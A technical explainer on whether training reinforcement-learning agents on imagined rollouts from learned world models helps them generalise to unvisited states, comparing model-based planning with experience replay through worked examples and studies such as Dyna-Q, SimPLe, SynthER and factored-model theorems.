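# Whether imagined rollouts from a learned world model let an agent generalise to states it has never visited

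## What are imagined rollouts, and what counts as a state the agent has never visited?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a program that controls a robot or plays a game, learns from the rewards that follow its actions. Real experience is often slow or expensive to collect, so many agents also learn a world model, a function that takes a state and an action and predicts the next state and usually the reward. The agent can then practise on transitions that the model generates, without further contact with the environment. A sequence of these transitions is an imagined rollout, and the number of model steps in it is the rollout length, written k.

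Training on imagined rollouts might reduce the amount of real experience an agent needs, but it is less clear what kind of improvement it brings. It could teach the agent something about situations it has never been in, or it could merely help the agent draw fuller conclusions from situations it has already met. Training on a plain record of past experience might do the latter just as well.

### States, values and the Q-learning update

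At each time step, the agent is in some state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r (a single number) and moves to a next state s′. Together, s, a, r and s′ make up one transition. In a maze, the state might be the agent's cell, the actions might be moves in four directions, and the reward might be 1 for reaching the exit and 0 otherwise. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions.

The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of its rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less. The return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at the second step adds 0.9 to the return.

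A value function estimates future return. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives the usual notation, in which V^π(s) is the expected return from state s under policy π, and Q^π(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in s and then following π. An agent that had the correct Q for the best possible policy could act well just by taking the action with the highest Q in every state.

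Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins proposed in 1989, estimates that best-policy Q from experience. After each transition the agent adjusts one estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in the next state. The reward plus the discounted maximum is the target, the bracket is the difference between the target and the current estimate, and the learning rate α sets what fraction of that difference the update closes. The target contains an estimate, Q(s′, a′), which may still be wrong. Updating one estimate towards another is called bootstrapping, and each such update carries reward information back by only one transition. An agent that learns from a transition only when it happens may therefore have to follow the same path many times before its estimates at the start of the path reflect a reward at the end.

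### Replay, world models and Dyna

A replay buffer removes much of that waste by storing the agent's real transitions so that they can be sampled again for later updates. *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Young, Ramesh and colleagues, 2022) points out that value can then spread back along observed transitions without the agent having to revisit each one. *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides, 2019) even counts replay as planning, which it defines as any extra computation that improves predictions or behaviour without new data. It also notes that a buffer has no transitions to offer from a state it does not contain. A world model will produce a prediction for any state and action, though that prediction may be inaccurate.

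Dyna is the scheme that put learned models to this use. The computer scientist Richard Sutton set it out in *Integrated Architectures for Learning, Planning, and Reacting Based on Approximating Dynamic Programming* (1990) and again in *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* (1991). A Dyna agent trains its policy or value function on real transitions and on transitions from a learned model, with the same update rule for both. Dyna-Q is the version built on Q-learning. In its simplest form, where both the values and the model are tables, it runs as follows:

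1. The agent takes an action a in its current state s and observes the reward r and the next state s′.
2. It applies the Q-learning update to this real transition.
3. It writes r and s′ into the model's entry for the pair (s, a).
4. It draws at random a state it has been in before, and an action it has taken there.
5. It asks the model for the reward and next state that follow from that pair.
6. It applies the Q-learning update to the model's answer.

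The agent repeats steps 4 to 6 a fixed number of times, then returns to step 1 and acts again.

Each of these rollouts starts from a stored state and stops after one prediction, so its length k is 1. For a longer rollout, the agent feeds the predicted state back into the model with a new action, and repeats this until it has taken k steps. From the second step on, the model is predicting from its own earlier output, so the rollout can reach states the agent has never visited, but it can also drift into states that do not exist in the real environment.

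Dyna-Q plans ahead of time, which Alver and Precup (2022) call background planning in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The agent keeps improving a stored value function on simulated experience, often for states far from its current one, and chooses actions by looking up the stored values. In decision-time planning, the agent uses the model to search ahead from its current state, picks one action, and usually discards the computed values. A chess program that examines thousands of continuations before each move works this way. Definitions of background planning vary slightly. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) ties it to the training phase, while Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, applies the term to any planning that does not immediately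 improve the agent's next decision. Dyna-Q's planning fits both definitions.

Whether imagined rollouts help with unvisited states depends partly on where they start. Background planning commonly starts them from states in the replay buffer, so it can improve values only in states that a rollout from a stored state can reach. Decision-time planning starts from the agent's current state, even if nothing like it is in the buffer. An agent could therefore handle a new state by searching when it chooses an action, even if its training rollouts never went near that state. Such success would be evidence that the model generalises, but not that training on imagined rollouts produced a policy that generalises.

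### One walk down a corridor

In a simple example, an agent moves along a row of five cells, with a side passage off cell 3. It starts in cell 1 and walks right, passing the side passage without entering it, until it reaches cell 5, where it receives a reward of 1 and the episode ends. Every other step gives a reward of 0. The discount is 0.9, all estimates start at 0, and the learning rate is 1, which works here because the environment has no randomness.

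During the walk, only the estimate for moving right from cell 4 changes. The first three moves each have a target of 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0, and the last has a target of 1. Without replay, a second real walk would raise cell 3's estimate for moving right to 0.9, and cell 1's estimate would rise above zero only on the fourth walk.

With replay, one walk is enough. Suppose the agent goes through its four stored transitions again and again, in the order in which they happened:

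| | Right from cell 1 | Right from cell 2 | Right from cell 3 | Right from cell 4 | Into the side passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the walk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After one pass | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| After two passes | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| After three passes | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |

Replaying the transitions backwards would compute these values in a single pass. A tabular world model yields the same values, since each of its entries copies a transition the agent experienced. The values are correct for walking to cell 5, and the agent has worked them out without taking another step. This is refinement, meaning better values or behaviour in visited states from more computation on the same experience.

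The last column never changes, because no stored transition begins with a turn into the passage. If the second cell of the passage held a reward of 10, the correct value of turning off at cell 3 would be 9, ten times the value of walking on, but the estimate would stay at 0 even after a million more passes. Generalisation, meaning better values or behaviour in unvisited states without real experience of them, would require the agent to apply something it learned in the corridor to the passage. If the agent could see a lamp over every cell that holds a reward, and had learned from cell 5 that lamps mark rewards, a model that took such features as input might predict the reward in the passage. A table cannot do this, because it treats every cell as unrelated to the others.

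A change in the estimated value of an unvisited place does not establish generalisation either. *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (Sutton, 1990) allowed Dyna-Q to imagine actions it had never tried, with the default assumption that an untried action gives no reward and leaves the state unchanged. In the corridor example, the model would therefore predict that turning into the passage leaves the agent in cell 3, whose best action is worth 0.9, and the estimate for turning would rise from 0 to 0.81. This change uses no evidence about the passage, so whether the new estimate is more accurate depends on what the passage contains.

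### Four grades of novelty

"Never visited" covers situations that require quite different things from a model, and an agent may handle one and fail in another.

The mildest case is an untried action in a visited state, such as turning off at cell 3. The state is already in the buffer and only the action's outcome is missing, which a one-step rollout can supply. Young and colleagues built such a case from three-by-three grid mazes. Their agents received every possible transition in mazes with one wall, but in certain mazes with two walls they received only the transitions along the path to the goal. In one of these mazes, the data for the bottom middle cell contained only the move to the right. To predict what moving up would do there, a model must have learned from the other mazes that the outcome depends on where the agent stands and whether a wall blocks the cell it tries to enter. This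 case lies on the border between refinement and generalisation, since the agent has visited the state but never seen the transition.

Unvisited states a few model steps away, such as the cells inside the corridor's passage, require more of the model. In another dataset that Young and colleagues used, the two-wall mazes contributed only the transitions that start in the cell furthest from the goal. One-step rollouts from that cell can only reproduce transitions already in the data. A ten-step rollout might reach the goal if the model predicts correctly at each intermediate cell, where it has no data for that maze and must work from its own previous prediction.

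A state, or a state-action pair, can also be an unfamiliar combination, meaning that its parts each occurred in training but never together. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a state as a list of factors, such as the positions of the agent and a block. The training data cover only some of the possible combinations of actions and the factor values seen in training, and the paper calls the rest the combinatorial gap. The rules of the environment have to stay the same between training and test, so a model that had learned them could in principle get every combination right.

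Their leading example starts from Push-T, a task in which the agent pushes a block to a target position. In expert demonstrations, the agent nearly always heads towards the block when it is far away. In their variant, Avoid-T, the agent must steer clear of the block. Every location and movement this requires appears in the training data, but the experts had little reason to pair them in the way Avoid-T requires. By this definition, an untried action in a visited state is also an unfamiliar combination if the agent has used that action elsewhere. It should still be graded separately, because a rollout can begin at that very state and the model has to get only one prediction right. A rollout from stored states may never reach an unfamiliar combination. In the mazes of Young and colleagues, for example, the walls stay put within an episode, so an agent with no data from a two-wall maze cannot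 reach one in a rollout from a one-wall maze, however good its model is.

The last grade is a state with features that never appeared in training, such as a red block when every training block was grey, or a patch of ice when the agent has only walked on dry floor. The data contain nothing about how ice behaves, so a correct prediction would have to come from another source, perhaps an assumption built into the model or earlier training on other data. Nam and colleagues exclude these cases from their benchmark because such cases may demand more than one should expect of a model that has learned reusable dynamics. This seems fair, since a failure on ice is little evidence of whether the model learned the dynamics of dry floor.

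The literal definition works well in a grid but less well elsewhere. When the state is a camera image or a set of joint angles, it almost never recurs exactly, so the agent would count as being in a new state at almost every step. Researchers then have to decide how near counts as visited. Nam and colleagues join the action, the agent's state and the state of the object or target into one vector, estimate how densely the training data fill the space of such vectors, and set the threshold at the density that 99% of the training vectors exceed. They then report the share of test vectors above it. A different threshold would change which states count as visited, so any claim about unvisited states in a continuous environment depends on such a choice.

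### Why a better score does not settle it

Papers on model-based agents often lead with a final score or a learning curve, but neither shows in which states the agent improved. Sutton's early maze experiment shows that an agent can improve greatly without generalising. The maze was a six-by-nine grid with a reward only at the goal. Sutton tested a system related to Dyna-Q that stores its policy and its evaluation of states separately, using 0, 10 or 100 imagined transitions for every real one. Halfway through the second trip, the agent with no imagined transitions had learned only the last step before the goal. The agent with 100 was already building a policy that would reach almost back to the start by the end of that trip, and it had generally found the shortest path by the fourth. Yet every learning process in the system used a table, so nothing the agent learned about one cell could inform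 it about another, and the faster learning came from refinement.

Replay produces the same kind of curve. When van Hasselt and colleagues gave agents more updates per real step in a similar maze, Q-learning with replay improved about as much as Dyna-Q with a neural-network model.

Planning can also raise a score by sending the agent to gather different data. Sutton tested Dyna-Q+, a variant that adds a bonus to actions the agent has not tried for a long time and lets planning spread that bonus back to earlier states. After 3,000 steps in one maze, Sutton opened a shortcut, and only Dyna-Q+ of the three systems tested found it. It had also learned the original, longer route faster than the same agent without the bonus. But it found the shortcut by walking there, so it had already visited those cells by the time it behaved well in them.

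A high score in mazes that are new to the agent does not by itself show that imagined rollouts helped, because a neural-network value function also generalises. Even when trained only on replayed transitions, it may give a sound estimate for a state it has never seen. To attribute the score to the rollouts, an experimenter needs at least to compare the agent with one trained only on replayed transitions, with the same number of updates and of transitions per update, and test both in the same unvisited states.

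A higher score doesn't prove that an agent has generalised, and an agent can also generalise without scoring higher. Suppose the side passage in the corridor is an empty dead end, and a model predicts every cell of it correctly. The agent's values in those cells are then better than the zeros or guesses it started with, and it would know the way out if someone put it inside. But its score from cell 1 is the same as replay had already achieved, because the best action at cell 3 is still to walk past the passage.

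## When is a learned model no better than a replay buffer?

In the corridor, a tabular model gave the same values as replay, because its entries only copied stored transitions. Van Hasselt and colleagues argue more generally that if a model matches every observed transition perfectly and the agent uses it only where it has already been, the agent might as well replay its experience. They reason that a model with errors should then probably do no better, other things being equal.

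The argument is sound but narrower than it may seem. Both the state and the action have to come from the buffer, since the buffer has no record of what an untried action would have done. The environment also has to be deterministic, or the model has to reproduce only the outcomes that occurred, because a model that had learned the true probabilities could supply possible outcomes that never happened. A rollout of more than one step may also reach states that aren't in the buffer. The argument applies to the simplest Dyna-Q agent, which draws both states and actions from memory and predicts one step, but not to many later agents.

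### Replay against a perfect model

*Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (Lin, 1992) introduced experience replay and compared it with learned models in a survival game. The agent collected food on a 25-by-25 grid while avoiding obstacles and four moving enemies, and could see only its immediate surroundings. After the agent had trained on 300 random layouts, Lin switched learning off and counted the food it collected in 50 layouts it had not played before.

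The agents with models looked one step ahead from their current state and simulated every action that still seemed promising. When they had to learn the model themselves, agents using replay consistently did better. The enemies moved partly at random, and the model often predicted their positions wrongly even after long training. In one of Lin's two studies, a Q-learning agent with a learned model did worse than one with neither a model nor replay.

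Lin then gave the agents the game's own simulator as a perfect model, and neither method had a clear lead. This result goes a little beyond the argument above, because the simulator also supplied the outcomes of actions the agents had not taken. It isn't conclusive, because Lin did not match the number of updates, and a one-step search from visited states is a narrow use of a perfect model.

Lin also considered that a model can generalise and so provide experience the agent never had, but thought it unclear whether this experience would help, since value functions also generalise. An argument for imagined rollouts therefore has to show that the model gets something right that a value function trained on the same data would get wrong.

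An inaccurate model can also do worse than replay. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained tabular agents in a grid of four connected rooms, with a model that initially gave some probability to every possible outcome. Planning one step forward from stored states learned more slowly than replay and took 2,000 episodes to catch up. When they added a 20% chance of a random move at each step, forward planning never settled on the best policy. The model drew the next state and the reward independently, and they suspect it sometimes combined the state from one outcome with the reward from another.

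Running a model backwards, to predict which state and action might have led to a stored state, gave faster learning than running it forwards. A bad backward prediction may only change the value of a state that does not exist, rather than corrupting the value of a real state as a bad forward prediction does.

### Where the two are exactly equal

For linear functions, the model and the data are equivalent even at unvisited states. In *An Analysis of Linear Models, Linear Value-Function Approximation, and Feature Selection*, Parr, Li and colleagues (2008) studied prediction, which means estimating values under a fixed policy. They described each state by a list of numerical features and estimated its value as a weighted sum of them. Let Φ be the feature table with one row per state, P the transition probability matrix, R the vector of expected rewards and w the weights.

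The direct method looks for weights at which the remaining bootstrapping error has no component along any feature:

Φᵀ(R + γPΦw − Φw) = 0

The model-based method first fits a linear model by least squares. A matrix F predicts the next features and a vector b predicts the reward:

F = (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ΦᵀPΦ and b = (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ΦᵀR

It then solves this model exactly by finding the w that satisfies w = b + γFw. Multiplying both sides by ΦᵀΦ gives back the direct equation, so the two methods arrive at the same weights.

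Suppose states have one feature, x, the discount is 0.9, and the data consist of two transitions, one from x = 1 to x = 2 with a reward of 1, and one from x = 2 to x = 1 with no reward. The least-squares model predicts a next feature of 0.8x and a reward of 0.2x. Solving the model for a value function wx gives w = 0.2 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.8), or about 0.71. The direct equation reduces to 1 − 1.4w = 0, which gives the same w, even though the model is poor and predicts 0.8 as the successor of 1 when the true successor is 2. An unvisited state with x = 3 gets a value of about 2.14 from either method, so the model adds nothing to generalisation here.

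Vanseijen and Sutton (2015), in *A Deeper Look at Planning as Learning from Replay*, strengthened the result by proving that a model-based method and a replay method can produce the same sequence of value functions during learning, as well as the same final one. *True Online TD-Replan(λ)* (2025) continues in this direction with a method that replays all past experience at every time step, using multi-step targets, and an equivalent incremental algorithm that is efficient.

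These equivalences hold only if the value function and the model use the same features and the fitted model has a finite solution. Parr and colleagues guarantee a finite solution only when the spectral radius of F (the size of its largest eigenvalue) is below 1/γ. Vanseijen and Sutton's result applies only to prediction and relies on a non-standard form of replay.

The comparison is harder for control, where the agent also improves its policy. Parr and colleagues show that their equivalence holds each time a linear algorithm evaluates its current policy, but the algorithm may never settle on a single policy. The equivalence does not carry over to neural networks, even for evaluating one policy, because a network that predicts next states and a network that predicts values can generalise differently from the same data. A tabular model also has no advantage over replay in deterministic environments,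 where Young and colleagues proved that it rules out no value functions beyond those the data already rule out.

### Why replay is stable and a model may not be

A model can also make learning diverge, so that the value estimates grow without limit. This can happen when an agent combines function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning. Learning is off-policy when the states the agent updates are distributed differently from those its policy would visit. Van Hasselt and colleagues analyse this risk for temporal-difference (TD) learning, which updates the values of states under a fixed policy much as Q-learning updates the values of actions.

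Their example has two states and no rewards, so every correct value is 0. State 1 has the feature 1 and state 2 has the feature 2. With a single weight w, the estimated values of the two states are w and 2w, and the correct weight is 0. The discount is 0.99. The agent picks state 1 for an update with probability d. From either state, the next state is state 1 with probability p.

The expected update multiplies w by 1 − αA, where α is the learning rate and A is the average of x(x − 0.99x′), with x the feature of the current state and x′ that of the next. The average of x² is d + 4(1 − d) = 4 − 3d. The averages of x and x′ are 2 − d and 2 − p. Therefore:

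A = 4 − 3d − 0.99(2 − d)(2 − p)

If A is positive, w shrinks towards 0 for any small enough learning rate. If A is negative, w grows at every expected update. Starting from w = 1 with α = 0.1, the results are:

| Chance of updating state 1 (d) | Chance of moving to state 1 (p) | A | w after 100 expected updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | −0.11 | 2.9 |
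| 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.77 | about 1,650 |

In the last row, the agent nearly always updates state 1, and the next state is nearly always state 2. The target for state 1 is then close to 0.99 × 2w, almost twice its current value, so w rises. This also raises the value of state 2, which is 2w, so the next target is higher still. Updates from state 2 would lower w, but the agent hardly ever makes them.

Uniform replay of complete episodes avoids this. Every next state in the buffer, except the last of an episode, is also the starting state of the following transition, so the agent updates states about as often as it uses them as targets. With one feature, this keeps A positive. For each transition, xx′ is at most (x² + x′²)/2. Each x′ either appears again as an x or is zero at the end of an episode, so the average of xx′ across the buffer cannot exceed the average of x². A is therefore at least 0.01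 times the average of x². Van Hasselt and colleagues prove stability for any number of features.

When a model generates the next states, nothing ensures this balance, even if the model is perfect. In the third row, p = 0.5 could be the true dynamics, and d = 0.75 could be due to chance in a small sample. With p at 0.5, learning diverges once d exceeds about 0.68. If the agent sampled four states from this environment, three or more would be state 1 with probability 5/16, and a perfect model queried from those states would make the weight diverge.

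The agent could also update from the states the model generates, which would restore the balance, but long rollouts tend to drift into unrealistic states. Targets that span several rewards before they bootstrap also reduce the risk of divergence. The guarantee for replay covers only linear prediction with uniform sampling, and prioritised replay, which samples some transitions more often than others, can break it. Divergence is possible, but not necessarily common in practice.

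### Rainbow against SimPLe, and what came after

Van Hasselt and colleagues tested their case in 2019 on 26 Atari video games. Earlier that year, Kaiser and colleagues had introduced SimPLe, an agent that trains its policy only on transitions from a learned model of the screen. SimPLe played each game for 102,400 steps, about two hours, and compared well with Rainbow, an agent that learns by replay. But Rainbow's settings were meant for 50 million steps. Van Hasselt and colleagues adapted them to the smaller number of steps by updating the agent after every step instead of every fourth, starting replay after 1,600 steps instead of 20,000, and using targets that spanned 20 steps instead of 3.

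The adapted Rainbow matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 steps and was roughly 25% ahead by 100,000. It used 3.2 million replayed transitions, while SimPLe used 15.2 million imagined ones. The paper counts 17 wins for Rainbow, although its table of final scores shows 16. SimPLe won some of its games by wide margins. In Pong, for example, it scored 5.2, while Rainbow scored −19.3, barely above random play.

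The experiment showed that an agent can learn from a small amount of real experience without a learned model. It did not isolate the effect of replacing imagined transitions with replayed ones, because the agents also used different learning algorithms and networks. Rainbow only roughly equalled SimPLe when its targets spanned 5 steps instead of 20, so its lead depended partly on a setting unrelated to the source of the transitions. Rainbow also used prioritised replay, which the stability proof does not cover.

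Later world-model agents outscored the adapted Rainbow, whose median score was about 16% of the way from random play to a human player's score. On the same games and budget, EfficientZero, from Ye, Liu and colleagues' *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), achieved a median score above the human score. EfficientZero uses its model to search ahead, which van Hasselt and colleagues had expected to help. IRIS, from Micheli, Alonso and Fleuret's *Transformers are Sample-Efficient World Models* (2022), bears more directly on their argument because it trains its policy entirely on imagined rollouts. It beat the human score in 10 of the 26 games.

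Replay-based agents improved as well. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) reached human-level scores by training a larger network on replayed transitions. A learned model is therefore no longer a handicap on this benchmark, but these agents differ in too many ways for their scores to show what the imagined transitions contributed.

Results on simulated robots are mixed too. *Prioritized Generative Replay* (Wang, Frans and colleagues, 2024) compares several agents after 100,000 steps. On a running task, DreamerV3, which trains on imagined rollouts, averaged 362, while REDQ, which replays stored transitions, averaged 607. On a reaching task, DreamerV3 averaged 808 and REDQ 734, but that gap is small compared with the variation between runs.

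### Kernel models

Some methods lie between a buffer and a conventional world model, and help show what an invented transition can add. In *Organizing Experience* (2018), Pan, Zaheer and colleagues built a model directly from stored transitions. To predict the outcome of an action in a given state, it finds stored transitions with the same action and a similar state, picks one at random, favouring closer matches, and returns a slightly varied copy of its outcome. A function called a kernel scores how similar two states are.

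This model can make predictions for states that are not in the buffer, and for actions the agent has not tried in a given state if it has taken them in a nearby one. But the predicted next state will always be close to one the agent has reached. The model can also run backwards and generate several states that might have led to a given one, while a buffer contains only the predecessors the agent came from.

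Pan and colleagues first compared Dyna with replay in grid worlds, using tables and the same number of planning updates. When Dyna chose states the same way replay did, it had no advantage. It did better only when it prioritised states with large errors and added their predecessors to the queue, and its advantage grew with the size of the grid. Because the methods used tables, the gain can only have come from updating known states in a better order.

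The reason for the model's advantage is less clear in continuous environments. In River Swim, where the agent must keep swimming against a current to reach a large reward, every version of Dyna with the kernel model came within 85% of the best policy's total reward in 20,000 steps, and no version of replay did. Predecessors helped here too, but the versions without them still succeeded, so filling in between stored states may also have contributed. Pan and colleagues did not separate the two effects.

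### Generated replay

*Synthetic Experience Replay* (Lu, Ball and colleagues, 2023) uses a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into realistic samples by removing the noise in small steps. The method, SynthER, generates the state, action, reward and next state of a transition together. It can therefore generate new starting states as well as outcomes, whereas a rollout from the buffer starts from a stored state. But SynthER does not chain its predictions, so it never follows a trajectory step by step into new states.

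A generator that reproduced the buffer perfectly would return only stored transitions, and the argument about perfect models would apply again. Any benefit must therefore come from how it fills the gaps between stored transitions. Lu and colleagues tested this by training SynthER on 15% of a dataset from a simulated walking robot. They measured how far each generated transition lay from the nearest real one and checked its outcome against the simulator. SynthER's transitions were largely correct. They were generally further from the data than copies of real transitions with added noise, yet they were more accurate, even at large distances.

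It is harder to tell whether novelty caused the better scores. Lu and colleagues replaced entire datasets with 5 million transitions generated by SynthER and trained three existing algorithms on them. On the full datasets for walking and running robots, most of which held at least a million real transitions, average scores hardly changed, going from 59.0 to 60.0 for one algorithm, 62.1 to 63.7 for another, and 92.9 to 92.6 for the third. When they cut the walking data to between about 20,000 and 200,000 transitions, SynthER helped a lot, in one case coming close to the original score with 3% of the data.

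The noisy copies helped much less on these reduced datasets, so adding more altered transitions was not enough by itself. But the gains from generated data are also consistent with a simpler explanation, that varied data keep a network from memorising a small sample. A network about six times larger than the standard one scored only slightly higher on the original data (59.5 against 59.0), but reached 65.9 with generated data.

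Quantity also matters while the agent is still collecting experience. Lu and colleagues used SynthER's data to train Soft Actor-Critic, a common replay-based algorithm, with 20 updates per real step instead of the usual one. They cite earlier work in which the same increase, without generated data, lowered the algorithm's average performance, so SynthER seems to have made the extra updates usable. They did not test whether this improved behaviour specifically in unvisited states.

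Wang and colleagues came closer to separating the effect of novel data from the effect of more data. Prioritized Generative Replay uses the same kind of generator as SynthER but steers it towards transitions that score highly on a measure of relevance. The most successful measure was curiosity, the error of a separate network that predicts the next state, which makes the generator produce more of the kinds of transitions this network has not yet learned to predict. On a task with a four-legged walking robot, the method scored 928 on average, compared with 727 for SynthER, with the same network design, share of generated data and number of updates per step.

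Several controls narrow down the cause of the gain. Replaying real transitions in order of curiosity did not produce the same gain, so choosing better among stored experiences was not enough. The outcomes of the generated transitions were about as accurate as SynthER's, which rules out better predictions as the cause. More generated data did not reliably help either. The method still learned well when 75% of each batch was generated, but at 87.5% both it and SynthER failed badly, even though each batch contained as many real transitions as before. Steering towards high rewards scored 510 on the walking task, worse than no steering, because the policy saw plenty of rewarding states but little about how to reach them.

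The gain therefore came from the kind of transitions generated, most plausibly from their novelty. But curiosity also changed the agent's behaviour, and as training went on, its real experience contained more unfamiliar transitions than SynthER's did. Wang and colleagues' method still did better when they gave the other agents a direct reward for curiosity, so exploration is unlikely to account for the whole gain. Even so, the agent may have already visited some of the states in which it improved.

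## Why might a model generalise where a value function trained on the same data does not?

Value functions generalise too, as Lin noted, so training one on a model's predictions of new transitions might only add a second source of error.

Young and colleagues give a partial answer, which is that a model learns more from each transition. Q-learning uses the next state only to look up its value, so two next states with the same estimated value produce the same update, whereas a model has to learn to predict which of them occurs.

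### Two ways to narrow down the value function

Their Theorem 1.1 concerns deterministic environments in which every episode ends and rewards are not discounted. The agent knows the reward function r(s, a) but not the transition function p(s, a), which gives the next state. It does know that p belongs to a class H of candidates. Each candidate has one optimal value function, and these form the set H_Q. The agent can use a dataset D of observed transitions to shrink H_Q in two ways.

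It can check the value functions directly, and keep every q in H_Q that satisfies the Bellman optimality equation on each observed transition from s to s′:

q(s, a) = r(s, a) + max q(s′, a′)

The remaining functions form the set H_B(D). This is close to running Q-learning on a fixed replay buffer until it converges.

Alternatively, the agent can check the models. It discards every candidate p that contradicts an observed transition, and keeps the optimal value functions of the candidates that remain. These form the set H_M(D). The theorem has three parts:

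1. Every function in H_M(D) is also in H_B(D), so checking models never leaves more possibilities open.
2. For some classes and datasets, H_M(D) is strictly smaller.
3. If H contains every possible transition function, as it does for a tabular model, the two sets are equal.

Part 1 holds because a model's optimal value function satisfies the Bellman equation at every state and action in that model. If the model agrees with the data, it predicts the real next state for each observed state-action pair, so the equation also holds on the data.

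### A countdown and two bits

Young and colleagues prove part 2 with an example. A state consists of a countdown and two bits, so in (2, 0, 1) the countdown is at 2, the left bit is 0 and the right bit is 1. The countdown falls by one at each step, and the episode ends after the action taken at 0. That last action earns a reward of 1 if both bits are 1, and every other reward is 0.

There are three actions. One flips the left bit, another flips the right bit, and the third does nothing. The agent doesn't know this, but it does know that each bit's next value depends only on the action and that bit's current value. It has six transitions:

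| State | Action | Next state | True value | False value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | Flip left | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (2, 0, 0) | Flip right | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (2, 0, 0) | Do nothing | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (2, 1, 1) | Flip left | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (2, 1, 1) | Flip right | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (2, 1, 1) | Do nothing | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 |

To know the dynamics, the agent has to know, for each bit, what each of the three actions does to a 0 and to a 1. That makes twelve unknowns, so there are 2¹² (4,096) candidate models. Each transition settles one unknown for each bit, so the six transitions settle all twelve and leave a single model. The values computed from that model are the true ones. After flipping the left bit in (2, 0, 0), for example, the agent can flip the right bit, reach (0, 1, 1) and collect the reward. Doing nothing in (2, 0, 0) is worth 0, because the agent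 then has two bits to flip and only one action left.

The false value function is 1 in (0, 1, 1) and 0 everywhere else. On each of the six transitions, the reward is 0 and the function gives the next state a value of 0, so the Bellman equation holds as 0 = 0 + 0. The function also belongs to H_Q, because it would be correct in a world where every action set both bits to 0. The first row of the table rules out that world, because it shows a bit changing from 0 to 1. But the Bellman equation compares only values, and the false function gives (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0) the same value. An agent that relied on this function would have no reason to prefer any action until the last step, when its choice no longer matters.

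The problem can remain even after the agent has experienced the reward. Young and colleagues add a fourth action with known effects, which sets both bits to 1 and carries a penalty of 1. They also add an episode in which the agent takes this action and then collects the reward. A slightly altered version of the false value function still satisfies the Bellman equation on all the data.

The six original transitions contain no state with a countdown of 0, so the agent has never visited the rewarding state, but the model correctly predicts how to reach it. A Dyna agent could use these predictions only if its rollouts were long enough to collect the reward, which takes three steps from (2, 0, 0) or (2, 1, 1). If a rollout stopped earlier, the agent would have to rely on its value estimate for (0, 1, 1), which no transition had trained.

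### Factored structure

The model's advantage depends on capturing the fact that the bits evolve separately. A tabular model could record all six transitions exactly and still predict that every action at a countdown of 1 leads to (0, 0, 0). Nothing in the data contradicts this prediction, and if it were true, the false values would be correct.

Part 3 of the theorem generalises this reasoning. Any function in H_B(D) is the optimal value function of some table. Suppose the agent overwrites that table's entries for the observed pairs with the next states it saw. The Bellman equation holds at those pairs because the function is in H_B(D), and it still holds everywhere else because the other entries are unchanged. The function is therefore optimal for a table that agrees with the data, so it is also in H_M(D).

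A state space is factored when the state consists of several variables and the next value of each depends on only a few of them. This can reduce how much a model has to learn. With 20 bits that each depend only on themselves and the action, a table needs 1,048,576 entries per action, while a factored model needs 40.

The value function often can't be split up in the same way. In the example, each bit changes independently, but the reward requires both, so the value of having the left bit at 1 depends on the right bit and the countdown. A model can therefore predict what happens in an unfamiliar combination one part at a time, while a value function may have to learn the value of the combination as a whole.

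Young and colleagues also tested an open grid in which every cell has its own input, so the state cannot be broken into factors. With limited data, the agent trained on a model's rollouts did worse relative to one trained on replayed experience as the grid grew. The model could at best memorise the transitions already in the replay buffer, and it did so imperfectly.

### An exponential gap, and how to close it

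Young and colleagues built their theorem on an earlier and more dramatic result from Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2018). *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes* constructed environments in which an agent without a model needs exponentially more experience than an agent with one.

Their construction works like a combination lock. The agent makes a series of choices between −1 and +1, which the state records. At the end, each choice that differs from a secret sequence becomes a 2, and the rest stay the same. The agent earns a reward of 1 only if the final state contains no 2s. Suppose the secret is (+1, −1, +1) and the agent tries (+1, +1, +1). The final state is (+1, 2, +1), which shows that only the middle choice was wrong. An agent that models each entry separately can work out the whole secret from one attempt, whatever its length, whereas an agent that sees only the value of the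 final state learns just that this sequence failed. With 20 choices, that second agent has 1,048,576 sequences to search.

Sun and colleagues call an algorithm model-free if it has access to a state only through the values that a set of candidate functions assigns to it. When that set contains only the optimal value functions of the candidate models, they prove that any model-free algorithm needs on the order of 2^H episodes, where H is the episode length. A model-based algorithm needs only polynomially many. The proof alters the lock so that any mistake turns every entry into a 2. A model-free algorithm can't tell the altered lock from the original, and no algorithm can open the altered one much faster than by trying sequences one at a time.

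This definition fits deep reinforcement learning poorly, because a Q-network receives the state itself as input and could in principle detect which entries are 2s. Dong, Luo and Ma (2019), in *On the Expressivity of Neural Networks for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, object that the result requires a set containing exactly the optimal value functions, whereas large networks can represent many others. They also note that the result depends heavily on the reward being sparse.

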